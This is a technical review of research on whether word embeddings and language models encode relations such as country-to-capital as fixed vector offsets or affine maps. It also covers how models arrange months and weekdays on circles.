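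Excluding the starting word from the possible answers probably explains much of the success with "up" and "down", since the two words appear in similar contexts and have similar vectors. When Fournier and colleagues allowed the question words as answers, word2vec's accuracy on lexical relations fell from 6.3% to 0.6%.

For encyclopedic facts, accuracy instead rose slightly, from 19.8% to 20.3%. Adding candidates can raise accuracy only if the right answer to some questions was one of the excluded words, as in "Mexico is to Spanish as Bolivia is to what?" Many-to-one relations produce such questions, and the usual rule of excluding the question words makes them unanswerable. Allowing those words is also flawed, because a program can then answer correctly by repeating a′, which is "Spanish" in this example.

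Reversing the questions is another check, because a constant offset should work equally well in both directions. In Linzen's test, accuracy on American cities fell from 69% to 17% when the task was to find the city from the state. Linzen attributes this to the relation being many-to-one. California has many cities, so the state alone doesn't determine which one is the expected answer. Accuracy on capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, although each country in the test has only one capital. Part of the drop therefore comes from how many other words lie close to the answers.

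### Measuring the offsets directly

Fournier and colleagues argue that these faults discredit the test but not necessarily the offsets. They propose two scores computed by comparing the offsets with each other, without searching for an answer.

The *offset concentration score* measures how parallel the offsets of a relation are. It scales each of the N offsets to length 1 and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of different offsets:

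OCS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} o_i·o_j

A constant offset would score 1, and offsets in random directions would score about 0. But mismatched pairs can also score above 0. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the one from France to Beijing.

The *pairing consistency score* corrects for this by comparing the true offsets with offsets made by shuffling the second words so that no true pair remains. The score is the probability that the cosine similarity between two randomly chosen true offsets exceeds that between two randomly chosen shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every similarity between true offsets is higher than every similarity between shuffled ones.

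The invented coordinates from the first section show how the two scores can differ. The steps from France (0, 3) to Paris (5, 7) and from Japan (0, 7) to Tokyo (5, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.22. The wrong pairings, France to Tokyo and Japan to Paris, both give the step (5, 0), so their similarity is 1. The concentration score is positive, but the consistency score is 0 because the wrong pairs are more parallel than the right ones.

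For word2vec, Fournier and colleagues report these averages:

| Group | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | .295 | .111 | .851 |
| Derivation | .156 | .088 | .679 |
| Encyclopedic facts | .198 | .170 | .559 |
| Lexical relations | .031 | .015 | .539 |

Inflection clearly passes this test, although its offsets are far from parallel. Derivation does better than encyclopedic facts here, but it scored lower on the analogy test (15.8% against 19.8%). Most of the agreement among encyclopedic offsets remains when the word pairs are shuffled, so it depends more on where the two classes of words lie than on which words are paired. These are group averages, however, and capitals may well be an exception.

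Fournier and colleagues tested six sets of word vectors, and in all six the consistency scores for lexical relations were barely above chance, between .508 and .552. One of the six, Numberbatch, also draws on ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. It had the best score for inflection, .924, but only .552 for lexical relations.

*Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues, 2020) examined 19 sets of vectors. Across BATS, the average cosine similarity between offsets ranged from only 0.05 to 0.11. When no words were excluded as possible answers, adding the average offset did worse in all 19 sets than a method by Aleksandr Drozd and colleagues that uses no offset. To find the capital of France, this method looks for a word that belongs to the same class as "Tokyo" and is close to "France". On one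 set of GloVe vectors, it scored 0.54 and the average offset scored 0.41 on a measure that combines finding the right answers with ranking them highly.

Kennedy and colleagues did better still, at 0.64, by fitting a flat boundary between the first and second words of a relation and moving each first word perpendicular to that boundary. This method also adds a fixed vector, but the vector is chosen to separate the two classes rather than to match the pairs. They combined it with the same check on the word's class. Their result is good evidence that "is a capital" has a direction, but much weaker evidence that one vector leads from each country to its own capital.

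### Hypernyms and local maps

*Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2014) showed that hypernym offsets are similar only within local groups of word pairs. In its Chinese word vectors, the offset from "prawn" to "shrimp" resembled the one from "goldfish" to "fish", and the offset from "carpenter" to "laborer" resembled the one from "clown" to "actor", but the "carpenter" offset was very different from the "goldfish" offset. In a plot of the offsets, animals and occupations formed separate clusters.

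Fu and colleagues first replaced the offset with a matrix Φ, chosen so that Φx was as close as possible, on average, to the hypernym of x. A single matrix was still too crude for all words, and it gives each word only one output, whereas "dragonfly" has both "insect" and "animal" as hypernyms. They therefore separated direct hypernyms from indirect ones, grouped the pairs in each set by their offsets, and fitted one matrix per group. Performance on their development data was best with 20 groups of direct pairs and 5 of indirect ones.

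To check whether y is a hypernym of x, the program finds the group whose typical offset is nearest to y − x, applies that group's matrix to x, and accepts y if the result is close enough to y. It also accepts y if a chain of accepted pairs links x to y. Of the pairs it accepted, 80.5% were correct, and it found 68.0% of the true pairs. An existing method based on Wikipedia and a thesaurus was more precise, at 92.4%, but found only 60.6% of the true pairs.

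These maps can be used to check a proposed pair, but they are less useful for finding a word's hypernym, because choosing the matrix requires a candidate y. The program also missed most true pairs when the two words were very similar, finding only 9.5% of those with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The need for separate direct and indirect maps is consistent with the proof that no nonzero offset can exactly represent a transitive relation. But no proof rules out a single offset that takes both carpenters and goldfish to their immediate categories, so the clustering by subject was a shortcoming of these particular vectors.

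### One pair can have several relations

Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were, for more than 5,000 comparisons. The cosine similarity of the pairs' offsets predicted the ratings best for pairs such as "farmer, tractor". It failed completely for synonyms, for contrasts such as "old, young", and for pairs such as "fire, cold", where the second word names something the first lacks. Taking the lengths of the offsets into account improved the predictions for the last two, but they were still worse than for most other relations.

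People's ratings also depended on the order of the pairs. Of 500 comparisons, 77 gave significantly different ratings when Chen and colleagues reversed the order, where chance would produce about 25. "Angry, smile" followed by "exhausted, run" averaged 4.76 out of 7, but the reverse order averaged 2.36. Someone who reads "angry, smile" first may think of what an angry person doesn't want to do, and an exhausted person doesn't want to run. Someone who reads "exhausted, run" first may think of running as the cause of exhaustion, but smiling doesn't cause anger. Cosine similarity is the same in both orders, so it cannot reproduce this effect.

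A third experiment used triples of word pairs, such as "nurse, patient", "mother, baby" and "frog, tadpole". People rated the analogy between the first and second pairs highly (5.44 on average over twelve triples), as they did the analogy between the second and third (5.43), but they rated the analogy between the first and third much lower (2.99). The offsets of word2vec and GloVe showed no significant difference of this kind.

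The middle pair, mother and baby, belongs to two relations, caring for someone and having young. If both relations were exact offsets, both would equal f(baby) − f(mother), so the offset from nurse to patient would have to equal the offset from frog to tadpole. Better training cannot fix this as long as each word has one vector. But the ratings concern which relation people have in mind, so they don't show that either relation on its own lacks a consistent offset.

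### Proofs, data and word senses

The lexical relations fail roughly where the proofs imply they would. Synonymy and antonymy hold in both directions, so the only constant offset that could represent either exactly is zero, which has no direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that a short difference between vectors represents similarity better than any particular direction. Both of Fournier and colleagues' scores discard length, so they would not detect a relation represented that way. For antonyms, the scores also depend on the order of the words in each pair, because writing "down, up" instead of "up, down" reverses the offset.

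But the proofs explain only some of the failures. The algebra allows a constant offset from "life" to "lifeless" or from "cat" to "kitten", yet the vectors that Gladkova and colleagues built from word counts scored 0% and 2% on these relations. The low score for "lifeless" may be due to rare words. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since verbs paired with nouns in "-er" (such as "provide, provider") scored 2% while male and female pairs of similar frequency scored 25%. Settings also affect accuracy, which for people's nationalities was 19% when the program counted words up to two places away and 3% when it counted up to four.

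Words with several senses make the groups harder to compare. Gladkova and colleagues removed words that can be more than one part of speech from the inflection and derivation groups, but kept them in the other two because removing them would have left mostly rare words. Inflection may therefore have scored higher than lexical relations partly because its words were less ambiguous. But derivation had the same filter and still scored far below inflection, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of inflection's lead over lexical relations.

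Single-word vectors also appear to lack some of the information needed to represent relations. *pair2vec* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2018) learns a vector for each pair of words from the text that connects them, such as "neither hot nor cold". These pair vectors added information to ordinary word vectors, especially for encyclopedic and lexical relations. Word vectors trained on nearby words may represent what "hot" and "cold" have in common but not that they are opposites. In that case, no function of the two vectors, including an offset, could recover the relation.

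## Do language models answer relational questions by adding a fixed vector?

For some relations, language models add nearly the same vector every time. They can also answer in ways that word embeddings can't, because they compute an answer over many layers and can collect information about a word before using it.

### Inserting a vector for capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a vector that changes the output of GPT2-Medium, a small model with 24 layers, from a country to its capital. They gave the model one worked example and asked for the capital of Poland. They applied the final readout to the activation after each layer, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. From layer 15 to 18 the top token was "Poland", and from layer 19 onwards it was "Warsaw". The MLP block at layer 19 caused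 the change, so they saved the vector that this block added.

The vector was tested on other countries with nonsense prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue this prompt with "China", and nothing in it suggests capitals. Replacing the MLP outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector made "Beijing" the top token.

They repeated this with many countries, and with vectors for two other tasks. The right answer ranked first in 21.3% of cases for capital cities, 53.5% for capitalizing a word and 7.8% for the past tense. Most of the failures were partial. On average, the vector raised the correct capital city from about tenth place to about third, but for roughly 37% of countries it had no real effect, and for Armenia it produced Vienna. Subtracting the capitalization vector pushed words towards lower case, as expected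 of an offset.

The saved vector came from a question about Poland, so it contains nothing specific to China. The information that selects Beijing must come from the activation or from the parts of the model that process it afterwards. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) describes this mathematically by treating an answer's vector as the sum of a part common to the whole task, a part specific to the answer, and noise. Adding the common part to any word that belongs to the task should then give the right answer.

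Merullo and colleagues concluded that the model uses this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for capitals. In an appendix, they examined three relations in which several subjects can share an answer: animals and their categories, people and their nationalities, and countries and their languages. The subject did not rise to the top in the middle layers for any of the three, as "Poland" had for capitals. However, they didn't insert any vectors for these relations, and noun plurals, which are one-to-one, mostly lacked the pattern too.

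They also suggest that the subject might not appear because the model has already found the answer at the subject's position in the text, and attention can copy it directly from there. In that case, the missing pattern would reflect where the model retrieves the fact and wouldn't show whether an offset could represent the relation.

The results were also weaker in GPT-J, a larger model with 6 billion parameters. The capitalization vector worked well, but the vectors for capital cities and the past tense had only small effects.

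### An affine map from the model's own derivatives

Hernandez and colleagues tested the more general idea that each relation is an affine map. Let s be the middle-layer activation at the last token of "Miles Davis". Let o be the final activation from which the model predicts the word after "Miles Davis plays the". The layers in between compute o from s, so o = F(s) when the rest of the prompt is held fixed.

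F is nonlinear, but close to any one subject s₀ a first-order Taylor approximation describes it well:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the *Jacobian*, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes as the j-th number in s changes. Multiplying out gives an affine map Ws + b with

W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀.

Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight subjects for each relation. This requires no training because both come from the model's own computation. If F were affine, J would be the same for every subject and the map would be exact.

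For four relations they checked, the actual change in o between two subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W predicted, probably because the model rescales its activations between layers. They therefore multiplied W by a constant β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

*Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which the map and the full model have the same top token. Average faithfulness over all relations was 43% with β at 1 and 59% with β at 2.25. With β at 0, the output is b, which gives every subject the same answer, and that answer still matched the model's 17% of the time.

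A map could agree with the model without capturing anything the model uses, so Hernandez and colleagues added a causal test. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final activation o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and calculated the change in s that should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They added Δs to the activation for Miles Davis, ran the remaining layers and checked whether "guitar" was the top prediction. To compute Δs, they inverted W only along its strongest directions, because W shrinks many others almost to nothing and a full inverse would amplify the noise in them. The edit succeeded 81% of the time on average. This is probably higher than faithfulness because the change in s only has to be roughly correct when the model's own later layers compute the output. The vector b cancels out of o′ − o, so this test supports W but doesn't show whether adding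 b is part of the computation.

The dataset had 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, and each model was tested only on facts it answered correctly. The map matched the model for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations. The clearest failure was the relation between companies and their chief executives, on which no method exceeded 6% faithfulness. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, so it seems to retrieve this knowledge nonlinearly.

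The maps can also recover answers that the model doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence again for the model to complete. GPT-J completed only 2% of these prompts truthfully. When they applied the relation's map to the activation at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases. The subject's activation evidently often still encoded the true answer when the model repeated the falsehood.

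### Why the offset alone did badly

Hernandez and colleagues fitted a constant offset, o ≈ s + b, for comparison. It was less faithful than the full map for all four kinds of relation in the dataset: facts, common sense, grammar and social bias.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) further separated the effects of the map's matrix and its added vector, using relations from BATS, the analogy test described earlier. On 14 relations between forms of a word, such as plurals and derived nouns, the full map reached 95% faithfulness in GPT-J and the matrix alone reached 90%, while the purely additive versions could not reproduce these relations. On the other relations, the full map reached 61% and the matrix alone 40%, so the added vector mattered more there.

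They found a similar split in Llama-7b across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese:

| Relation | Matrix only | Full map |
|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | 56% | 68% |
| Thing to its colour | 19% | 70% |

Adding b alone scored 45% on colours, well above the matrix alone. Addition can do well here, even though colours are a many-to-one relation, because there are few common colours. Adding a vector that makes the most common ones more likely will often give the right answer.

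Word forms score low here, although inflection was the group closest to a constant offset in word embeddings, because the two tests measure different things. In a word embedding, both words have vectors in the same space. Here s comes from a middle layer and o from the last one, and the two layers may store the same information along different directions. Suppose the middle layer stores number (singular or plural) in its first coordinate and the last layer stores it in its second. Even if the step from singular to plural were constant within each layer, no single vector added to s would give o for every noun. The low scores show that the model does not get from the middle layer to the last one by addition, but the relation could still be an offset within one layer.

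### Why capitals work and fathers fail

A many-to-one relation can't be an exact offset, but an affine map can represent it easily, because W can shrink the differences between subjects that share an answer. One-to-one relations don't have this problem, but their results vary widely. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, for the 28 relations whose subjects are named things. The map for capitals was 87.5% faithful and the one for fathers 7.5%. The table compares several relations with Hernandez and colleagues' results for GPT-J.

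| Relation | Different answers | Subjects per answer | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 24 | 1.0 | 92% | 92% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 1.0 | 88% | 88% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 63.6 | 76% | 95% |
| Person to native language | 30 | 30.6 | 65% | 92% |
| Landmark to continent | 5 | 189.4 | 56% | 92% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 11.7 | 41% | 47% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 1.0 | 14% | 7% |
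| Person to father | 968 | 1.0 | 7% | 7% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 1.0 | 6% | 5% |

Several many-to-one relations do very well, and the one-to-one relations appear at both ends of the table.

**The small number of possible answers** is part of the reason. When the answer is one of five continents, an affine map can often be right while using little information about the subject, particularly because 74% of the landmarks in the dataset are in Antarctica. Valer and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model gives the same probabilities for every input. An affine map with W = 0 then reproduces the model's output perfectly, but this fit is not evidence of how the model represents the relation. They propose checking how much the model's answers vary before interpreting a good fit.

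The number of different answers a relation has doesn't alone determine how faithful its map is. GPT-J's maps reached 93% to 98% faithfulness for comparatives, superlatives and past tenses, which have between 57 and 79 different answers. The map from a Pokémon to its evolved form reached only 15%, although that relation has fewer answers (44). In OLMo-3, faithfulness correlated only weakly (0.36) with the number of subjects per answer.

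**Scoring only the first token** inflates some results. Many university names begin with "University", and OLMo-3 gave that token as its answer for 54 of 91 people. If the map outputs the same token, it counts as a match even if the map contains no information about which university someone attended. Rohweder and colleagues found a more extreme case with the years when presidents were born or elected. The tokenizer separates the space from the year that follows, so the first token from both the map and the model was a space, and they agreed 100% of the time. After correction, faithfulness fell to 74% and 79%.

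This can't explain the failure for parents. More than half of the distinct names of fathers and mothers in the dataset share a first token with another parent's name, which makes a match easier, but the maps still failed.

**What the subject's activation already contains** better explains these failures. A map built from eight people can't have memorized the parents of anyone else, so it can be right about a new person only if that person's activation already contains information that points to the parent's name, in a form that W can pass on. A model might instead look the name up later, after combining the person with the question, in which case the full model would answer correctly but the map would fail.

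Rohweder and colleagues tested this idea with an *entity lens*. They averaged Jacobians calculated for the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", applied the average to a subject's activation, and recorded how highly the result ranked the answer to a specific question, such as what the country's capital is. The lens has no information about which relation will be tested, but its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the 28 maps.

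To check that the lens measures how strongly a subject evokes the answer, they also had the model write freely about each subject. The text mentioned a country's capital 29% of the time, but a person's father only 11%. Across 14 relations, these rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the right answer in its top five.

The lens has clear weaknesses. On six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. For one of them, Qwen3 8B, it was 0.34 until Rohweder and colleagues put a line break before the prompt, which raised it to 0.66. The lens also underestimates how well the maps do on relations like the one between a name and a gender, where there are only two answers but nobody is "known for" theirs. On the relations with parents and chief executives, the maps do even worse than the lens predicts. Both the number of answers and the content of the activation therefore seem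 to matter.

Within a single relation, the lens poorly predicts which facts the map will get right, with a median correlation of 0.24. Ambiguous names are one cause. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top tokens included "Jewish" and "Israel", which suggests that the model was representing the rabbi Henry Sobel instead.

An answer may become prominent because of **how often the training text mentions it together with the subject**. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted these joint mentions for 25 relations in the training data of OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. In the OLMo models, the correlation between these counts and success on Hernandez and colleagues' causal test was 0.82. Success was nearly complete once a relation's subject-answer pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for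 OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held from early in training, so the count mattered more than the stage of training.

The link was weaker in Rohweder and colleagues' data, where joint mentions had a correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness. The two studies measured success and counted differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. There is also some evidence for the link within a single relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and the model gave the correct capital for all of them. The map found 7 of the 9 capitals from the original dataset, but only 5 of the 13 for added countries, which are rarer in text.

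Frequency and prominence are probably parts of the same explanation, with frequency leading to prominence. If "France" and "Paris" often appear together in the training text, a model can predict that text better by adding information about Paris whenever it processes "France". Most people's fathers are rarely mentioned, so adding information about them would improve predictions little. The evidence for this is only correlational so far. A direct test would be to train models on texts that differ only in how often a relation appears.

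### Selecting a fact that is already there

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of how an activation can hold many facts at once. In this theory, a subject's vector contains a separate block for each relation, such as birthplace or occupation, and the MLP selects the block for the relation being asked about.

As a simplified example, suppose the first two numbers in a vector encode a birthplace, with (1, 0) for London, and the last two encode an occupation, with (0, 1) for physicist. A physicist from London is then (1, 0, 0, 1). To answer a question about occupation, the model adds (−1, −1, 0, 0), giving (0, −1, 0, 1). The MLP then applies a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves (0, 0, 0, 1), which encodes only "physicist".

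For a given question, the model adds the same vector to every person's activations. The ReLU then removes the differences between physicists born in different cities, so these physicists' activations all end at the same point. Because they started at different points, the step as a whole is not a constant offset.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store the facts for N subjects and R relations this way with 6R log N + 1 dimensions. Multiplying the number of subjects by a thousand therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions per relation. They also trained small models on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Each relation randomly paired each subject with a different answer. The models learned the predicted structure, and a linear map for each relation could recover its answers from the subject vectors.

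To check whether the MLP was selecting answers or had memorized them, the researchers invented new facts, calculated subject vectors to encode them, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model answered many of the new questions correctly. When the vectors were too short to encode all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were answers about the right subject but the wrong relation.

In these experiments, being one-to-one did not make a relation harder, which supports the view that the father relation fails in real models for some other reason. The synthetic facts did not vary in frequency as facts in real text do. The evidence for large pretrained models is less direct. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on three such models to predict answers from subject activations, using facts from Wikipedia. The probes got 53% to 55% right, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the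 most common answer. This shows that the activations contain the answers in linear form, but not that the models select them as the theory describes.

Rohweder and colleagues tested how the matrix W and the vector b each contribute to these maps in a pretrained model. They swapped the matrices between the maps for capitals and largest cities, using the 22 countries mentioned above. The original map for capitals got 12 right. It also got 12 right with the matrix for largest cities, but none with b alone. The original map for largest cities got 12 right, compared with 8 when it used the matrix for capitals. For 24 athletes, swapping the matrices for "plays the sport" and "plays the position" changed the number of right answers by at most two.

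At least for these pairs, then, the vector determines which relation the model answers, and the matrix mostly extracts information about the subject from the activation. Even the matrix from the neutral "is known for" prompt gave 21 sports and 18 positions, though only 7 capitals. Fathers and mothers would have been the hardest test, since both answers are people, but those maps almost never gave the right name in the first place.

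### Offsets in the right subspace

If related relations can share a matrix, they may differ only by an offset after it is applied. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found this for capitals in Llama-2-7b. They compared activations from the same layer, which avoids having to match a middle layer to the last one.

Feucht and colleagues built their matrix from attention heads, the parts of an attention block that copy information from one token to another. Some heads in this model copy a word's meaning and others copy its spelling. They added up the weight matrices that determine what the 80 strongest meaning heads copy, and multiplied every activation by the sum. This keeps the information about meaning and suppresses most of the rest. They built a second matrix the same way from the spelling heads.

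Feucht and colleagues then ran the word2vec analogy test. For capitals, 47% of the answers were right with the original activations and 80% with the meaning matrix, about as many as when the model answered the question itself after five examples. The spelling matrix was better for changes such as "code" to "coding". Both matrices worked just as well with only 256 of their 4,096 dimensions.

The test was harder than the usual analogy test because the words in the question counted as possible answers, but easier because all the candidates came from the same dataset. Even so, the increase from 47% to 80% on the same questions suggests that unrelated information in the activations can hide a good offset. A poor result on raw activations is therefore weak evidence that a relation has no offset.

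Other relations still failed after the transformation. Feucht and colleagues expected this for opposites, because adding the same offset can't turn a word into its opposite and also turn the opposite back into the word. But the pairs in their test all went in one direction, from words like "likely" to words like "unlikely", so this limit doesn't by itself explain the failure. For tasks such as finding a word's first letter, they point out that many words share an answer. This rules out an exact offset but not an approximate one, so it doesn't fully explain the failure either.

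Feucht and colleagues' method may also explain why Merullo and colleagues' inserted vectors worked. On the project's web page, Feucht and colleagues speculate that the late MLP blocks in GPT2-Medium add their vectors within the space that the meaning heads write to, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Order of mention

A fixed vector works most clearly for facts that the model has just read. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Averaging this change over many lists gives a vector that moves the model from the first fact to the second.

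Zhou added such vectors to activations for new lists of four facts, with different names and foods. If a list began "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding the vector to a question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth". Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Adding random vectors of the same length almost never produced the intended answer.

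No fixed offset could map each name to its food, because the pairings are arbitrary and change with every list. The vector only has to change which fact the model retrieves, and the later layers take the food from the list. The right vector depends on the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. On lists like this, vectors chosen by the order of the facts gave the intended answer in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, while vectors chosen by the order of the names never did.

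Zhou used a separate vector for each of the twelve possible moves between four facts, so the experiment doesn't show that one vector can lead from any fact to the next. A single vector seems unlikely to do this, because later positions in a list lie closer together in the activations than earlier ones.

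## How do models represent cycles such as weekdays and months?

Weekdays and months return to their starting point, so no nonzero constant offset can take every one of them to the next. Language models arrange them in calendar order around a circle, so a rotation can take each one to the next. However, the one model whose calculations researchers have traced closely answers calendar questions by ordinary addition, then converts the sum back into a day or month. It doesn't use the rotation that the circular arrangement suggests.

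### A feature that needs two dimensions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea that models represent every concept along a single direction. Any set of points in a plane can be described with two coordinates, so they first had to define when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of separate one-dimensional features.

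They call a feature *reducible* if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that either are statistically independent or form a mixture. The parts are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, as might be true of latitude and longitude. They form a mixture if only one is active at a time, as when a model gives each breed of dog its own direction. A feature that can't be split in either way is *irreducible*.

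A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates depend on each other, however the axes are rotated. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8. Both coordinates are also nonzero almost everywhere on the circle.

Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each condition. To test for independence, they find the rotation at which one coordinate gives the least information about the other. To test for a mixture, they find the narrow band around a straight line that contains the most points. If the days were seven exact points, a line through any two would contain two-sevenths of the data. A ring with activations in the gaps between days would therefore count as more clearly irreducible than seven separate points. Researchers disagree about whether anything meaningful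 lies in those gaps.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Rebuilding a circle takes many dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, so they grouped similar vectors and examined the part of each activation that a group could rebuild. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score combining the two measures. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

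The circles are compatible with some claims about linear representation. For example, a single direction can identify Monday, even though "next day" is not a constant offset. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 with Monday at (1, 0), every other day has a first coordinate below 0.63, so a linear probe that applies a threshold of 0.8 to that coordinate detects Monday perfectly.

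### Why word counts produce circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circles by how often words appear near each other. For every pair of words i and j, they compute

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. M_ij is positive for words that appear together more often than they would by chance and negative for words that do so less often.

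Programs like word2vec approximately learn the leading *eigenvectors* of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. Each eigenvector contains one number for every word, and multiplying that number by the square root of the eigenvalue gives one coordinate of the word's embedding.

The central assumption is that M_ij depends only on the interval between months i and j. For example, January and February appear together about as often as November and December do. The circle follows from this assumption in five steps.

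1. Number the months from 0 (January) to 11 (December), and write C(d) for the entry of M for two months that are d months apart. The calendar wraps around, so C(d) = C(12 − d). Every row of the matrix contains the same twelve numbers, shifted one place from the row above.
2. Choose a whole number k and give month j the value cos(30°kj). With k = 1, these values form a wave that completes one cycle per year. With k = 2, it completes two.
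3. Multiply the matrix by this list of values. The result for month i is the sum of C(d) cos(30°k(i + d)) over all twelve values of d. Each cosine equals cos(30°ki) cos(30°kd) − sin(30°ki) sin(30°kd). The sine terms cancel in the sum, because a month d places ahead and a month d places behind have the same C and opposite sines.
4. This leaves λ_k cos(30°ki), where λ_k is the sum of C(d) cos(30°kd). The matrix has only rescaled the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k. The same calculation works for the sine wave and gives the same eigenvalue.
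5. If λ_k is positive, month m therefore gets a pair of coordinates proportional to √λ_k cos(30°km) and √λ_k sin(30°km). These place the twelve months on a circle with a radius proportional to √λ_k, moving 30k degrees per month.

For k = 0, every month has the same value, so subtracting the average removes this component. For k = 6, the cosine alternates between +1 and −1 and the sine is zero for every month, so this frequency adds a single coordinate instead of a circle.

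The circle with k = 1 dominates because nearby months appear together most often. For example, if C halves with each extra month of separation, λ₁ is about twice λ₂ and just over three times λ₃. A plot of the two strongest directions shows the months in calendar order, going once around a circle, and the faster waves bend that circle into other dimensions.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked these predictions on 17 million words of Wikipedia. Exact symmetry would give two equal eigenvalues for each k. The measured pairs were 2.17 and 1.59 for k = 1, and 0.88 and 0.76 for k = 2. The median step was 31° per month on the first circle and 66° on the second, where the theory predicts 30° and 60°. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.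 Because "May" is usually a verb, they kept only the 16% of its occurrences that looked like dates.

In these embeddings, moving to the next month rotates the first circle by 30°, the second by 60°, and so on. A single matrix can perform all these rotations.

The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues set the entries in M for all pairs of months to zero, and the months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They explain that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the months can be ordered by the words that appear near them. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

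Historical years don't wrap around, and the same theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. A linear probe can recover the year from a position on this curve, and it becomes more accurate as it uses more of the waves. But because the curve bends, the step from one year to the next changes direction, so "next year" is not a constant offset.

The proofs apply to word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that activations, such as those of Gemma 2 2B, match the predicted shapes. Unlike word embeddings, language models can also use context. When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of months became more circular from layer to layer.

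### Chords and stars

The argument about months generalizes. Suppose reshuffling a set of words, such as moving every month forward by one, leaves every entry of M unchanged. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the embeddings have enough dimensions, their dot products reproduce M, so the reshuffling leaves those unchanged too. It therefore preserves all lengths and angles, so it must act on the embeddings as a rotation or a reflection.

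Storan and colleagues prove a more detailed version that gives the coordinates for any finite group of reshufflings and for many continuous ones. The coordinates come from the group's *irreducible representations*, the smallest sets of matrices that combine to build every other representation of the group. For the months, these correspond to the circles derived above.

One test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. *Transposition* moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and *inversion* exchanges major and minor chords. The order of these operations matters, unlike the order of two shifts in the calendar. Assuming that both operations leave the statistics unchanged explained 82% of the variation in M, almost as much as the 83% explained by assuming this for transposition alone. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one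 of minor chords, arranged in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. Transposition rotates these circles, and inversion reflects one onto the other. The embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

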